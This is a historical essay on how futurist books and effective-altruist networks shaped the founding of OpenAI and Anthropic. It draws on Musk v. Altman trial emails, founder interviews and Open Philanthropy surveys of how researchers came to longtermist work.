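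Altman proposed regulation. He wanted governments to monitor anyone getting close to building a superhuman machine, fund safety research, and require precautions such as human approval for each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman machine would also have to follow Isaac Asimov's rule against harming humanity, though Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement it.

### From the first email to the announcement

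Less than three months later, Altman proposed building AI himself. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he argued, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. Vinge had made the same argument against a ban in 1993.

The argument is incomplete because, even if nobody can stop AGI, a second well-funded laboratory may bring it closer and leave less time for safety work. Founding one is a good idea only if its founders are so much more careful than Google as to make up for the lost time.

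The dates below come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and The Verge's list of court exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman asks Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". |
| 24 June | Altman proposes a lab of seven to ten people. Five would govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replies, "Agree on all". |
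| October | Altman suggests a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. |
| November | Musk suggests the name Freemind. He wants to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google, and promises to cover whatever others don't give. |
| 8 December | OpenAI files its papers as a nonprofit. Musk and Altman swap drafts of the opening paragraphs of the announcement. |
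| 11 December | OpenAI goes public. Altman has heard that DeepMind is about to make its recruits "massive counteroffers". |

In June, Altman also wrote that he would wait for the lab to get going before releasing a planned letter about regulation, although his blog posts had called only for government action.

Altman described his plan as AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk liked the name Freemind because it sounded like the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the final drafts, both men wanted AI to extend individual human wills rather than be controlled by a few people. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that this was better than a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". Elektor's *OpenAI* set this remark beside Bostrom's question of how anyone would control such an entity.

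OpenAI's founders had accepted Bostrom's worry about a single winner. Their solution was to give many people similar AI systems so that they could keep each other in check, which works only if AI improves more slowly than Bostrom expected. If it improves very fast, whoever gets ahead first may stay ahead, even if many people started with the same code.

### A blog post reaches the founders

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this objection on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which was popular with rationalists. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argues that if AI progresses gradually, the main question is who controls the machines, and OpenAI's approach makes sense. It contrasts this with what Alexander called a hard takeoff, in which an AI might be about as intelligent as a cow in January and far beyond any human in February. He referred readers to Bostrom's book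 for the full argument.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers emailed the post to Musk. Musk forwarded it to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He summarized the problem accurately: if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his view, "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was useful for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup".

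In the early emails, this is the clearest case of the founders discussing a piece of futurist writing. The post prompted Sutskever to state in writing the reason for withholding some of their work, in the terms that Bostrom's readers used. It probably didn't give the founders the idea. In June 2015 Altman had already raised the question of what to publish, and in November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

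Sutskever came to AI as a student in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, where he helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The wording is close to Vinge's 1993 phrase "establish initial conditions", though Sutskever had studied mathematics and could easily have arrived at it on his own. He wrote these emails to colleagues and had no obvious reason to impress the public, though in the 2017 email he was also asking for money.

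### What the founders said later

Musk testified on 28 April 2026, the first day of testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company exists because Larry Page of Google called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favors humans over the digital life-forms of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said the conversation took place in 2015. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he wasn't taking the danger seriously. Musk told the jury that he found Page's position "insane" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

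Earlier accounts disagree about when this quarrel happened. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson described one at a birthday party in 2013, while *The New York Times* put one at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If July 2015 is right, Altman had already proposed the lab and Musk had already agreed to the plan, so the quarrel can't have been the original cause, though it could have made Musk more determined and more generous.

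Musk also stood to gain from this version. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the grounds that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and his case was stronger if the charity had been founded to protect humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk really cared about beating Google.

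Musk's emails support both motives, saving humanity and beating Google. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief", and that he would give up time at Tesla and SpaceX for it. Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The two motives are hard to tell apart in someone who thinks the winner of the race will rule the world.

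Altman testified on 12 May that the founders felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when they asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman was defending his job and his company, and he needed Musk to look power-hungry.

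A September 2017 email supports his main point. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control, and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". But in the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. OpenAI (2024) also published emails, genuine but selected by the company, to show that Musk himself questioned the nonprofit structure from the start.

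Neither man credited a writer in his reported testimony, but Altman had done so three years earlier. In a Twitter post in February 2023, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase quoted in Alton's *Spectator* article *The end is nigh*. In the same post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and doing more than anyone else to speed AGI up, and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

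Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the founding of OpenAI was at least partly a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning against what the company was doing. It also suited Altman to present OpenAI as a product of the safety movement while that movement's best-known writer was attacking the company. He didn't explain what part Yudkowsky had played. Altman's 2015 posts make the claim believable, since he was using ideas from Yudkowsky's circle and showing drafts to the head of Yudkowsky's institute. But the founders never mention Yudkowsky in their collected emails from that year.

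Altman could also have heard these ideas from Peter Thiel. In a June 2015 email, Altman told Musk that Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator and by then "very involved". Thiel had backed both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, which Google had bought, so he knew more about DeepMind than most people in Silicon Valley. The email doesn't show what, if anything, he told Altman about either organization.

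Brockman has described his reading more fully than the other founders. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he starts with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which he read when he was learning to program. Turing suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Brockman loved the idea of a machine that could find solutions its programmers didn't understand. At Harvard he asked about doing AI research, saw programs full of hand-written grammar rules, and decided this wasn't what Turing meant.

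After 2012 he kept seeing news of deep learning and found that several of his smartest college friends were working on it. By then he was at the payments company Stripe, where he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety and the long-term future. The group read "various writings you could find online", which he remembered as philosophical and full of thought experiments. He didn't name any of them, but the group very likely read some of LessWrong, the obvious place to find such writing in 2015.

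Brockman concluded that he could best use his career to help AI "go slightly better than it would without me". When he decided to leave Stripe, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, sent him to Altman, hoping Altman would talk him into staying. Collison had read the drafts of Altman's posts on machine intelligence. Three minutes into their conversation, Brockman and Altman found that they both wanted to do something in AI.

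In this account, the online writings changed what Brockman wanted to achieve in AI. A paper Turing wrote for a philosophy journal had interested him in the field years before, and the deep learning results had persuaded him that the time was right. Brockman gave the interview as president of OpenAI, just before it announced a new model, and part of the conversation was about whether the company took safety seriously. It was therefore useful to him to recall an early concern with safety. But he also volunteered that he had wanted to start a company anyway, which makes his account less flattering and more believable.

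### The verdict, and what the exhibits show about reading

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). During the trial, the judge had said the outcome would depend on whose word the jury trusted (Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury applied a three-year limit and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so no court has decided whose account of the founding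 is true.

The trial made many of the founders' private messages public, and they contain surprisingly little about books. In their collected emails from 2015, nobody mentions *Superintelligence*, even though Musk and Altman had both recommended it in public. The book may still have influenced them, since two people who already agree that AI could kill everyone don't need to cite it to each other and can discuss practical matters such as salaries and office space.

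The references are mostly to well-known things. Musk took his ring from Tolkien. When he and Altman considered a Turing-related name for the lab, Musk wanted to avoid the Turing test because it sounded too much like replacing humans. On the witness stand, he explained the stakes by telling the jury he wanted a future like *Star Trek* and not like *The Terminator*. Bostrom had already complained in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that "for some bizarre reason" many people feel it is important to bring up science fiction whenever the conversation turns to the future of machine intelligence.

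## 2016 to 2021: effective altruism and the founding of Anthropic

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell discussed the Singularity Institute with Jaan Tallinn, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. Tallinn quoted a Google researcher who had told a conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". He also wanted research on tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave. Karnofsky was not persuaded and compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before anyone was using the internet. But by the end of 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he ran, had recommended grants of $3.75 million to the institute and $30 million to OpenAI.

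### How effective altruism got from poverty to AI

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with measurable results, mostly in international aid. That same year Karnofsky met some of the people who later became effective altruists. He described them in September 2016 in a long document about his changes of mind, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He associated them with Overcoming Bias, which he enjoyed, and altruism didn't yet seem central to the group. But they had unusual ideas about how to do good, and they pointed him to a five-page essay by Nick Bostrom called "Astronomical Waste". Its argument runs roughly like this:

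1. If humanity survives and spreads through space, the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
3. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is therefore worth more, on average, than anything a donor could do for people alive today.

If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average, more than any malaria charity could. The argument assumes that failing to create a happy person is as bad as losing one, which many people reject. When Karnofsky tried arguments like this on friends, they generally found them crazy "in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

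The essay is about existential risk in general. To focus on AI risk, a donor also has to believe that AI is a serious threat and that too few people are working on it. Karnofsky's new acquaintances believed both, largely because of Yudkowsky.

Over the next few years, the people who cared about poverty and the people who read LessWrong came together. In 2010 LessWrong ran an article urging readers to give generously and effectively, then held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. In 2012 Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, both became full-time organizations. The name "effective altruism" became prominent in 2013. By then, someone who had joined effective altruism to fund malaria nets was likely to meet people who thought AI mattered more.

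### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

On 11 May Karnofsky (2012) posted a critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He had read most of the Sequences and liked them. As he understood the institute's case, somebody might well build an AGI within 20 to 100 years, it would pursue a goal of its own, and nobody would be able to stop it. Researchers therefore needed a theory of how to make that goal "Friendly" first. He had three main objections:

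- A Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster at over 90%. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them, and the institute itself argued that a small mistake could be fatal.
- An AGI needn't have goals at all. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky called software like this a tool. An agent would calculate the best route and then drive it. He thought programmers could leave out the second step in an AGI too, and then ask it for help with safety.
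- The institute assumed a sudden jump to AGI. He expected specialized AI to change the world first, and thought it over 90% likely that the difference between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter.

He concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would raise it by encouraging people to build agents.

The objection about tools was the most original. Its weakness is that a machine that acts is faster and more convenient than one that waits for approval, so people in a hurry have a reason to build agents, as AI companies have since done. Karnofsky had considered this incentive, and replied that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore a theory of Friendliness. That is a good argument against funding the theory, but it doesn't make the agents any safer.

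He was also unimpressed by the institute as an organization. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. As far as he knew, its most famous supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had never endorsed its specific views on the record, and from their talks he thought they disagreed with those views. He didn't accept the Sequences as evidence that their author was unusually rational, just as he wouldn't accept enjoyable essays about basketball as evidence that the writer could play.

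Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's term for a demand that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The same argument would justify donating to any charity that claimed to be saving the future, however badly run. The institute's leading figures also rejected the argument. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft of the critique and said that he generally agreed with the complaints or thought the institute had yet to answer them clearly in writing.

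Karnofsky had not dismissed the danger, though. In June 2010 he had written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. That post supports his later recollection that he found the basic logic plausible from the start.

### What changed his mind

According to the 2016 document, he held back mostly because he assumed that any topic this important would have qualified experts. If they weren't endorsing the institute, he thought, they must have strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

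He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have a specific rebuttal. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully act on.

Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same arguments as the institute, but more clearly and carefully. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't persuade him, and no AI researcher used his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 finally convinced him.

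*Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind by prompting AI researchers to respond in public, not by giving him a new argument. From their responses, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments he had assumed probably didn't exist. He called this the most dramatic change in his thinking on the subject.

Researchers may lack a good rebuttal to Bostrom because they haven't thought about the question, so the lack of one doesn't show that he was right. Karnofsky concluded that no field had the relevant expertise and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff, so he gave more weight to their views. But people who spend years studying a danger have usually taken it seriously from the beginning, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real.

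He also credited progress in machine learning, though to a lesser extent. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring rewards, made him think an agent might be easier to build than a tool. Deep learning produces networks whose inner workings are hard to read, which made a tool that clearly explains its reasoning seem less likely. In 2015 he also changed his mind significantly about how soon AI might transform the world.

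Karnofsky said his social circle had played only a minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and much of what he believed about AI researchers came from friends in the field, whom he didn't name. By March 2017 he was also living with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. If they were among those friends, some of his evidence came from people who were already worried about AI, and he may have underestimated how much that mattered.

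### How readers became staff

Beckstead moved from reading about these ideas to a job funding them. He commented on GiveWell's 2010 blog post about AI and the Singularity Summit. He later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, where he led its grants for the growth of effective altruism. In October 2017 he was the investigator for the grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), which gave $3.75 million over three years to the organization Karnofsky had refused to recommend.

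80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, helped other people make similar moves. Karnofsky appeared on its podcast in February 2018. The episode's page listed "Job opportunities at Open Phil" first under further reading, above his essays on the Singularity Institute and on changing his mind (80,000 Hours, 2018). The listing doesn't show how many people applied, but Karnofsky had written in 2016 that effective altruism was supplying GiveWell and Open Philanthropy with strong candidates. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic. In a later interview for 80,000 Hours, he gave Wiblin a list of 39 projects he wanted people to take up.

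The grant to OpenAI was much larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and that it made a counterproposal to give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this partnership as well as on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. It also hoped that a safety program at a leading lab would make the subject respectable and create better jobs for researchers who cared about it. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, citing among other sources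 "Should AI Be Open?", the Slate Star Codex post that OpenAI's founders had discussed by email.

It also disclosed Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis and Christiano. Dario Amodei and Christiano were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy while working for the organization it was about to fund.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and that the real benefit was a major safety funder's public endorsement. This objection is serious because an endorsement can draw people who worry about AI into a company that is speeding it up, whether or not the board member changes anything. When Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky among the remaining directors.

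### What brought Anthropic's founders to AI

Daniela Amodei counted seven founders of Anthropic, including herself and her brother Dario, in a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026). The others are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann, who also came from OpenAI, is another co-founder.

Mann gives the clearest account of a book changing a career. On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, transcribed in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said he grew up on science fiction about civilizations spanning several galaxies, which made thinking machines easy for him to imagine. When he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016, the problem "became real" for him. He "immediately decided" that he had to join OpenAI, and did. He had heard of OpenAI only because a friend knew Greg Brockman.

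Mann was speaking nine years later, as a founder of a company that markets itself on safety, and people tend to make stories like this neater in hindsight. But he also disagrees with the book, which makes it less likely that he was repeating the expected story. He now thinks alignment is much easier than Bostrom suggested, because language models understand human values. He noted that *Superintelligence* is largely about keeping "God in a box", whereas people now give AI models access to the whole internet and their own bank accounts. He has also written that powerful AI might be the last invention humanity ever needs to make, which is I. J. Good's line from 1965.

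The evidence that futurist writing influenced Dario Amodei is secondhand. His sister told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that he first got interested in AI in college, after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006, so the dates fit, but he didn't go into AI for another eight years.

Amodei usually starts the story of his move into AI with biology. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that, within four years, a new treatment turned from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei switched from theoretical physics to biology during his graduate studies. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reports that while Amodei was studying proteins around tumors, he came to feel that biology was too complex for human researchers and that only AI could "bring us beyond human scale". He joined the Chinese company Baidu in November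 2014, where his team found that speech recognition kept improving smoothly as they added data and computing power. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he again said he had moved into AI because it was "actually starting to work", so even if Kurzweil's book gave him the idea, he acted on it because of the progress in neural networks.

Kantrowitz dates Amodei's interest in safety to his time at Google, which came after Baidu. Older evidence suggests it began earlier. Amodei read drafts of Sam Altman's essay on machine intelligence in early 2015, while he was still at Baidu, and Shane Legg recalls talking with him about AGI safety on and off over the years. Amodei may have become concerned about safety through a friend, through reading or through both, and no record shows which.

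Brown told an audience in North Carolina that in 2014 a few friends warned him AI might reach human level within 50 years (IANS (2026)). He thought it sounded crazy, but also that it would be the most important thing ever to happen to humanity, so he left conventional engineering and began teaching himself about AI. *Superintelligence* came out that year and his friends may have read it, but he didn't mention any book.

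Anthropic's filmed conversation *Building Anthropic* doesn't label its speakers, but one founder's story matches Brown's. He remembers telling advisers in 2016 that he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't great at math. Some replied that he would need to be "super good at decision theory", one of the Singularity Institute's main subjects. Then people at OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering. The writing on AI safety had raised a concern without giving most programmers a way to act on it, and OpenAI offered them jobs.

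Clark read scientific papers, and he mentions no futurist books in his account. As a journalist in 2014, he made graphs of how quickly programs were improving at recognizing images, but couldn't get stories about them published. He took research papers home in the evenings, including some of Amodei's from Baidu, and became convinced that "something completely crazy" was happening. In 2016 he asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter and double his salary, knowing it would refuse, and resigned the next morning.

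Kaplan, a physics professor for about six years, said he got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei, a friend from graduate school, kept showing him results from AI models until he agreed that the methods were very general. Kaplan then helped recruit McCandlish, another physicist, who had worked with him at Stanford and been Brown's roommate. Olah met Amodei and Kaplan on a visit to the Bay Area when he was 19, and later sat at the desk next to Amodei's at Google. The reasons Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah give are friends and AI results. These interviews contain no evidence that any of the three read futurist writing, though they may well have.

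Daniela Amodei studied literature and worked in global health, then in politics, and then for more than five years at the payments company Stripe. Brockman was her boss there for a time, and when he was starting OpenAI, she introduced him to her brother. She considered going back to public health before joining OpenAI in 2018. She liked that it was a nonprofit with a large mission, and thought it was "a little bit of a mess" that she could help organize. She and her brother moved in effective altruist circles at the time, and her career followed the movement's path from global health to AI. But she doesn't credit the movement's writing, and at Stanford she named *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, as her favorite book.

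### From safety research to a new company

At Google, Dario Amodei and Olah worked with colleagues on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper meant to connect safety to the machine learning of the time. One founder described it in *Building Anthropic* as "almost a kind of political project". Its backers chose problems that researchers would find reasonable and gathered credible authors from several institutions. The same founder talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing it, and now thinks it didn't cover the right problems. The paper made safety an acceptable research topic for people who would never have read a book about the singularity.

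Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to lead safety research. According to *Building Anthropic*, the safety team he started there did the work on scaling, partly because it hoped that forecasting AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. The team also wanted to train language models on human feedback, but small models weren't capable enough for that, so it had a safety reason to build bigger models, which also made AI more powerful. Amodei went on to lead the development of GPT-3, which was about 100 times the size of GPT-2 and used more than half of OpenAI's computing power.

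The scaling results persuaded the founders that there was little time. Brown said that research in 2019 showed them how much data, computing power and model size would produce a given level of intelligence. It cut his own estimate of the time until advanced AI from 50 years to under ten, and he said it gave the group the confidence that "ended up leading to the founding of Anthropic". Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling alone wouldn't give them good values. The first belief came mostly from experiments. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made the second familiar years earlier by arguing that an intelligent machine need not share human goals.

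They also no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. Mann recalled Altman saying that the company had safety, research and startup "tribes" that had to keep each other in check. Mann thought this was the wrong approach for an organization whose whole mission was supposed to be safety. Clark told Kantrowitz that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people at the company. Some at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to gain control.

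The group left in December 2020. One founder was reluctant because he didn't know whether more AI labs would be good for the world, and he long argued for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. Kaplan told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that he and Amodei wanted to keep their options open. An early list of possible names included Aligned AI and Sparrow Systems. The latter probably wasn't a reference to the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, since other names on the list referred to a swan and a sloth.

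### The first money

In May 2021 Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Tallinn had explained in 2020 that he invested in AI companies so that he could talk to their staff about safety. He had little need to do that at Anthropic, where several founders had led safety work at OpenAI. Given his beliefs, he probably invested to help put people who already shared his concern in charge of a leading lab, though he later had doubts about the investment. In either case, he was acting on a concern about AI that began with Yudkowsky's posts.

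Schmidt's reasons were more ordinary. He had met Amodei through Amodei's girlfriend, now his wife. He told Kantrowitz that he had to decide based on the people because there was "essentially no data" about revenue or a market. He thought Anthropic would be a very interesting research lab.

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put in far more. In 2022 FTX reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56% of the company. That implies a value for the whole of about

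$500 million ÷ 0.1356 = $3.7 billion.

The FTX investment was about four times the size of the entire first round. According to Kantrowitz, Bankman-Fried was one of several effective altruists who invested early, when the movement and the company were close. Amodei said Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI and cared about safety, but showed enough red flags that Amodei gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX went bankrupt that November and later sold its stake, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

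## 2020 to 2026: what surveys and interviews say about later recruits

Interviewers have often asked the founders of the AI labs about their reading, but few people have asked the researchers who joined the field later. The most detailed evidence about these later researchers comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the effort to recruit them.

### How Open Philanthropy measured influence

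In the autumn of 2020, 217 people answered an Open Philanthropy questionnaire about how they had come to do, or consider doing, longtermist work, which includes AI safety. Open Philanthropy had invited them mostly because its staff or advisers knew them and expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts about the results, warned that the data are mainly about success stories. Someone who read Bostrom, lost interest and went into unrelated work would not have been invited.

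Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways:

1. Respondents thought of anything since the age of 11 that had led them to do more good than people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. They then chose the four most important things. They had no list to choose from.
2. Staff counted how many respondents mentioned each organization, author, person or group anywhere in those answers.
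3. Respondents rated 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had picked in advance. "Slightly helped", "helped" and "helped a lot" were worth 1, 3 and 10 points, and the matching answers for "hindered" were worth the same with a minus sign.
4. Respondents chose the three items on that list that had helped them most.

These questions are about doing good, which is broader than joining a field. For example, OpenAI scored well when Open Philanthropy gave extra weight to the careers it considered most valuable, because the people in those careers included OpenAI employees, who tended to credit their employer.

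The table below shows roughly how respondents divided the credit. The right-hand column uses only the open question about the top four influences, because only that question let respondents weigh a friend or mentor directly against a book.

| Type of influence | Share among the 34 listed items | Share when particular people count too |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | not included | 30% |
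| Books, blogs and other content | 20–30% | 15% |
| Local groups and online forums | 10–20% | 10% |

Even the 15% for written content makes it look more important than it was. Respondents named 867 top influences in total, and only about 38% of these fitted into any of the four types. The others included a supportive family and a generally altruistic character. Written content therefore received about

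0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

of everything people named. This is probably a bit low, because Open Philanthropy counted 80,000 Hours as an organization even when somebody had only read its website.

The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer, though, scored near the top on most measures, level with organizations such as 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong, which respondents rated separately from Yudkowsky's essays, came near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Organizations and writing associated with the Rationalists tended to get more negative reactions than the rest, even when their overall score was high.

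The rankings depended a lot on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. It knew who had given each answer, and many respondents probably hoped for a grant or a job from it one day. Rose recommended mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's score. About a fifth of the 50 respondents whose answers staff examined closely had contradicted themselves, naming one item as a top influence in the open question and then choosing a different one over it from the list.

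### How people first heard about the ideas

Another person played some part in the first contact of 79 of the 217 respondents (36%), according to Open Philanthropy, including cases where a friend only recommended something to read. The share falls to about 26% if the friend has to be central to the story. Under that stricter rule, someone who hears a friend mention *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing, reads the whole novel and moves on to LessWrong counts as having come in through the novel. The 36% is probably too low, because staff worked it out from free-form life stories and some respondents may not have mentioned a friend who was involved.

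Jasper and Poulsen found that protesters were recruited through friends or through a message from strangers, and both routes were common among these respondents too. No friend or relative introduced more than two of the respondents, so these introductions didn't come from just a few recruiters.

Fewer respondents first met these ideas through Bostrom's work than through a class at school or university, which introduced nine people, or about 4%. Yet his works were among the top influences. He seems mostly to have persuaded people who had already come across the ideas elsewhere, as he had with Karnofsky.

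Some readers also encountered Bostrom's and Kurzweil's ideas secondhand, through a long post about superintelligence on the popular blog Wait But Why. For several respondents, the post was their first contact with the subject, though Open Philanthropy hadn't thought to put it on the list of 34. Kurzweil's own work came up only occasionally. This is consistent with Legg's story, because Open Philanthropy was looking for recent recruits. Their median year of first contact was 2015, when *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was 16 years old and *Superintelligence* was new.

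The median age at first contact was 20, and 27% were 18 or younger. On average, respondents said 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about the ideas. People who are happy with where they ended up may well wish they had started sooner, so their answers are weak evidence that reaching teenagers works better.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI labs, staff of safety organizations and promising beginners. It published some of the results only in 2026, after it had become Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) lists the influences that respondents most often named in their top four. Respondents again had no list to choose from. The table leaves out some of the organizations.

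| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

MacAskill and Ord are philosophers who helped start effective altruism. Ord also wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers about existential risk.

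The percentages for Yudkowsky and Bostrom can't simply be added, because one person could name both. The number of people who named at least one of them is between 37, if all 12 who named Bostrom also named Yudkowsky, and 49, if none did. So between 11% and 15% of respondents put the writing of one or both among their four main influences. Adding Ord and Alexander raises the upper limit to 70 people, or 21%, while the lower limit stays at 11%.

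Many more than 49 respondents had surely read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and some of the 82 who credited a university group probably read them there. The survey measures what people remember as decisive, which for most respondents was something other than a famous futurist author.

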